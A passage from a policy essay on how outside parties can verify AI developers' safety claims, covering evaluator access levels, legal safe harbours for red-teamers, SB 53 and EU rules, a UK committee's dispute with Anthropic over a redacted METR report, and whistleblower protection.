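Even AL1 gives evaluators much more than a public account does. If they measured a different failure rate from the one in the card, they could switch off the filters to see whether the filters explained the difference. At AL2, they could also compare their methods with the company's. Only AL3 includes the transcripts that would confirm most claims about a single observed behaviour.

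More of one kind of access can sometimes compensate for less of another. For instance, an evaluator who can see word probabilities needs fewer samples, and so less time, to estimate how often a model gives a particular answer. But an evaluator with one week can't make much use of thousands of pages of internal reports, and a complete list of training data may not reveal a backdoor.

Outside evaluators have often been short of time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week in 2025, and METR had ten business days with Opus 5.5. Longer testing can delay a release, and the developer may keep changing the model in the meantime, so the version tested may differ from the one released.

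Companies also worry about leaks. An evaluator can use word probabilities to work out details of a model's design, and one who works for several developers may carry know-how between them. Companies can reduce these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers, issuing temporary accounts and having evaluators read sensitive documents on site. *Expanding External Access* concludes that AL2 is already feasible for the leading companies. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, also recommends shared access levels and warns against letting security concerns impede safety-critical evaluation.

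A developer could print the access level next to each outside finding in its card. Readers would then know that a finding of no problems is weaker evidence at AL1 than at AL3, but not whether the evaluators had used their access well or whether the company had told them the truth. The four assurance levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* are meant to measure something closer to that.

### Legal protection for good-faith testing

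Critics who test a public model don't need special access, but the company can stop them. Ruling out a rare jailbreak can take tens of thousands of harmful requests, and the company may well close their account long before then. If its terms of service prohibit this kind of testing, it might also sue them.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Shayne Longpre and colleagues, 2024) proposes two protections for researchers who test a developer's models in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. Under a legal safe harbour, the developer promises not to sue them for this work. Under a technical safe harbour, it also promises not to suspend their accounts for it. Criminals could pretend to be researchers, so universities or other trusted bodies might vet applicants. Developers could also give reasons for suspensions and hear appeals.

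Developers that sign the EU code already agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their models after release, including versions with the fewest safeguards. They also agree not to retaliate against these evaluators for testing or publishing, as long as the evaluators meet conditions such as not deliberately disrupting the service. A developer can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days. It must publish its criteria for selecting evaluators, but it still chooses them, so a critic it turns down isn't covered by the commitment not to retaliate.

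A statute protecting researchers would cover more people than a company's own promise to them, and would be harder for the company to withdraw. In the United States, the Justice Department has had a policy since 2022 of not prosecuting good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. But prosecutors can change the policy, and it doesn't prevent companies from suing. It also may not cover someone who tests whether a model flatters its users, since that may not count as security research.

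A safe harbour makes it harder for a developer to silence critics whose results it dislikes, but it doesn't give them a right to see transcripts or training records. It therefore helps them check measured rates and negative findings far more than statements about process.

### Many researchers or a few assessors

Suppose 100 researchers with public access each have a 2 percent chance of finding a particular flaw, while one team with deep access has a 60 percent chance. If the researchers work independently, there is an 87 percent chance that at least one of them will find it. They lose this advantage if they all try the same popular prompts, and they cannot find the flaw at all if it shows up only in internal transcripts.

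A hundred researchers will also raise more false alarms. If each runs a different test with a 5 percent false-positive rate on a model without flaws, at least one will almost certainly report a problem. Others can check the report by repeating the test, which they can't do with a finding based on confidential records.

Giving 100 people deep access to a company's secrets would be risky. If each person independently had a 1 percent chance per year of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak within a year would be about 63 percent, compared with about 5 percent if only five people had access.

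These numbers are only illustrative, but they support using both groups. A large group of outsiders is good at searching a product for unexpected behavior, and a few assessors can then look up the cause. For example, an assessor with the company's configuration files could have explained within minutes why Fable 5 seemed less capable in July.

Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* proposes a network of research institutes at universities and nonprofits, with their own computing power and stable funding. The institutes would test models before and after release and publish their methods and results. According to the article, groups without a relationship with an AI company often can't get full access to its models or training data. A network would make readers less dependent on METR. But if every institute needed the companies' permission, the companies could favour the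 most lenient ones, so the proposal works better with a legal right of access.

The NTIA, a US federal agency that advises the president on telecommunications, recommended that the government encourage audits of certain models with private weights, and require them where the government had the authority. It also recommended that the government help independent researchers get access.

### What current rules require

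California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, while giving public bodies powers to check their claims. The paper notes that this approach has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. It also discloses that one author now works at Anthropic and another at California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under the law.

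| Rule | Status | What developers publish | What they show officials | Independent assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | A safety framework, and summaries of risk assessments when they release a model | Serious safety incidents, and summaries of risks from internal use | Not required, but they must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved |
| EU code of practice | In use since 2025; voluntary | Summaries of their framework and model reports, where needed to manage serious risks | The framework, full model reports and serious incidents | Required for the riskiest models, with exceptions |
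| US voluntary framework | Created under a June 2026 executive order | No known requirement | Their most advanced models, up to 30 days before release | By the government, on terms it hasn't made public |

The main duties in SB 53 apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer can publish the required risk summaries in its system card. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

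A developer can redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details from these documents. It must describe the redactions and give reasons as far as it can. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years, so investigators could later compare the two versions. This safeguard is weaker than a cryptographic commitment because the developer holds the only unredacted copy.

SB 53 gives developers a reason to be truthful, but no independent party has to check a system card before release. Even if an official checks one, readers may not find out, as The Midas Project's accusation about GPT-5.3-Codex showed.

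According to the Governor of California's press release *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), California has enacted SB 813, which creates a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. The press release also lists "Mandatory ongoing third-party oversight" as new, but this is only a recommendation from a report published in November, which also recommends independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment.

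The EU code goes further on paper, since it calls for outside evaluators and gives officials the full model report. A signatory can skip outside evaluation if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator after a proper search. *Expanding External Access* notes that the code doesn't specify what "appropriate" access means. Developers don't have to sign, and Meta declined when the code appeared. The AI Act binds developers whether or not they sign, and it set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could fine those with general-purpose models. The public sees only summaries of the model reports, so readers have to trust that officials read the full versions critically.

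American readers learn even less from the federal framework. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) explains that the June order disclaims any licensing requirement. Yet within weeks the government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models and asked OpenAI to limit a release. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* argues that the order reinforces the state's claim to assess a model before anyone else. It distinguishes this from access for independent evaluators, whose purpose is assurance. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. If a developer writes in a card that the government tested its model, readers can't tell what the test covered or what would have counted as failing.

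The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would bind developers only if it became law, so it doesn't make any current system card more reliable.

### Parliament's request for METR's unredacted report

A dispute in Britain concerns public officials' request for evidence that a company has withheld from readers. On 13 October 2026, the committee that wrote *Guardrails for growth* questioned representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Three weeks later, METR published a heavily redacted assessment of research at Anthropic.

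Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November. *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Byrne asked for the unredacted report, or the missing material in another form, and for the basis of each redaction. The redacted material included indicators of algorithmic progress, analysis of what might slow development, and projections of future models' results. Byrne gave the company until 4 December.

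Anthropic refused on the day of the deadline. White wrote that the redacted information was highly commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers, so the company would not give the committee the report or the omitted information. Byrne had asked about each redaction, but White gave this reason for the redactions as a whole. She also called METR's findings serious and said it was right for the committee to examine these developments.

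Byrne (2026) replied the same day in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, asking for a copy in confidence by Friday 11 December. He recognised the case for keeping commercially sensitive material unpublished but argued that this "does not preclude its confidential disclosure to a parliamentary committee". He added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

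Byrne is right that a reason not to publish something isn't automatically a reason to hide it from officials. White explained how publication could help rivals, but not why a confidential reading would. Anthropic could still reasonably fear a leak, since the committee has 11 members as well as staff. In 2018, another Commons committee obtained and published internal Facebook documents that a California court had sealed. Anthropic could reduce the risk by letting a few members and a technical adviser read the report in its London office without taking copies.

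Both of Byrne's letters were requests. Commons committees can also formally demand documents, but a demand is hard to enforce against a company whose records are abroad. The 2018 committee obtained the Facebook documents because the man who had them was visiting London.

If Anthropic agrees to the confidential reading, whether it helps the public reader depends on what the committee can say afterwards. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the hidden evidence doesn't support METR's conclusions. If the committee's adviser would notice such a problem 60 percent of the time, and the committee would announce it, a public statement that it found no problem should lower the reader's estimate to about 9 percent. If the adviser mostly relied on METR's explanations and would notice a problem only 10 percent of the time, the estimate would fall only to about 18 percent. If the committee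 had to stay silent whatever it found, the estimate would stay at 20 percent.

The committee could make its reading more useful by agreeing with Anthropic in advance on questions the committee would answer publicly, such as whether the redacted evidence supports METR's estimate and whether each redaction is commercially sensitive. Because the members come from three parties, a unanimous answer would be harder to dismiss as political. They could also use what they learned to write better laws, which would benefit the public even if readers of the report learned nothing new.

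### Employees as a source

Employees can reveal records that no outsider knew to ask for, but they can lose their jobs for doing so. At the start of October 2026, OpenAI parted ways with three safety researchers who, it said, had violated its rules for handling sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). Sinkewicz (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company had fired them for allegedly sharing confidential information with METR, an outside AI safety organisation. The researchers denied misconduct.

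Readers can't tell from an accusation and a denial whether OpenAI was right. That depends on what the researchers shared, what they had permission to share, and whether it concerned a danger or only a trade secret. OpenAI also works with METR officially, so the dispute may partly be about which conversations were allowed as part of that work.

The dismissals could discourage other employees from reporting problems, whatever the facts behind them. Suppose 20 employees know about a serious problem, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of reporting it to someone outside. The chance that at least one reports it is then 88 percent, so silence is fairly good evidence that the problem doesn't exist. If fear of dismissal lowers each employee's chance to 2 percent, the overall chance falls to 33 percent, and silence is much weaker evidence.

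SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks when they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to the attorney general, federal authorities, their managers, or colleagues with the authority to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. These provisions don't protect an employee who makes such a report to METR, because METR is neither a public authority nor part of the company.

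In a 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, current and former employees of AI companies asked the companies to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. EU law protects whistleblowers who go public in limited cases, for example if they have already reported a breach to the authorities and nobody has acted. In Britain, the committee lists insufficient protection for whistleblowers as one of ten gaps.

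An employee's account may be legally protected and still be wrong, because the employee may have seen only part of the evidence or hold a grudge, and chooses what to disclose, as a company does. Readers can judge such an account better when someone tests it in public. According to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), former OpenAI and Anthropic employees told the committee on 13 October why they had left over safety concerns, and members immediately put this evidence to the companies' representatives.

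An employee's information may be most useful as a tip. If the law let staff speak confidentially to an approved auditor, the auditor could ask the company for the relevant record as part of a wider request and publish what the record showed. Readers wouldn't have to rely on the employee's word, and the company would have more trouble identifying the employee.
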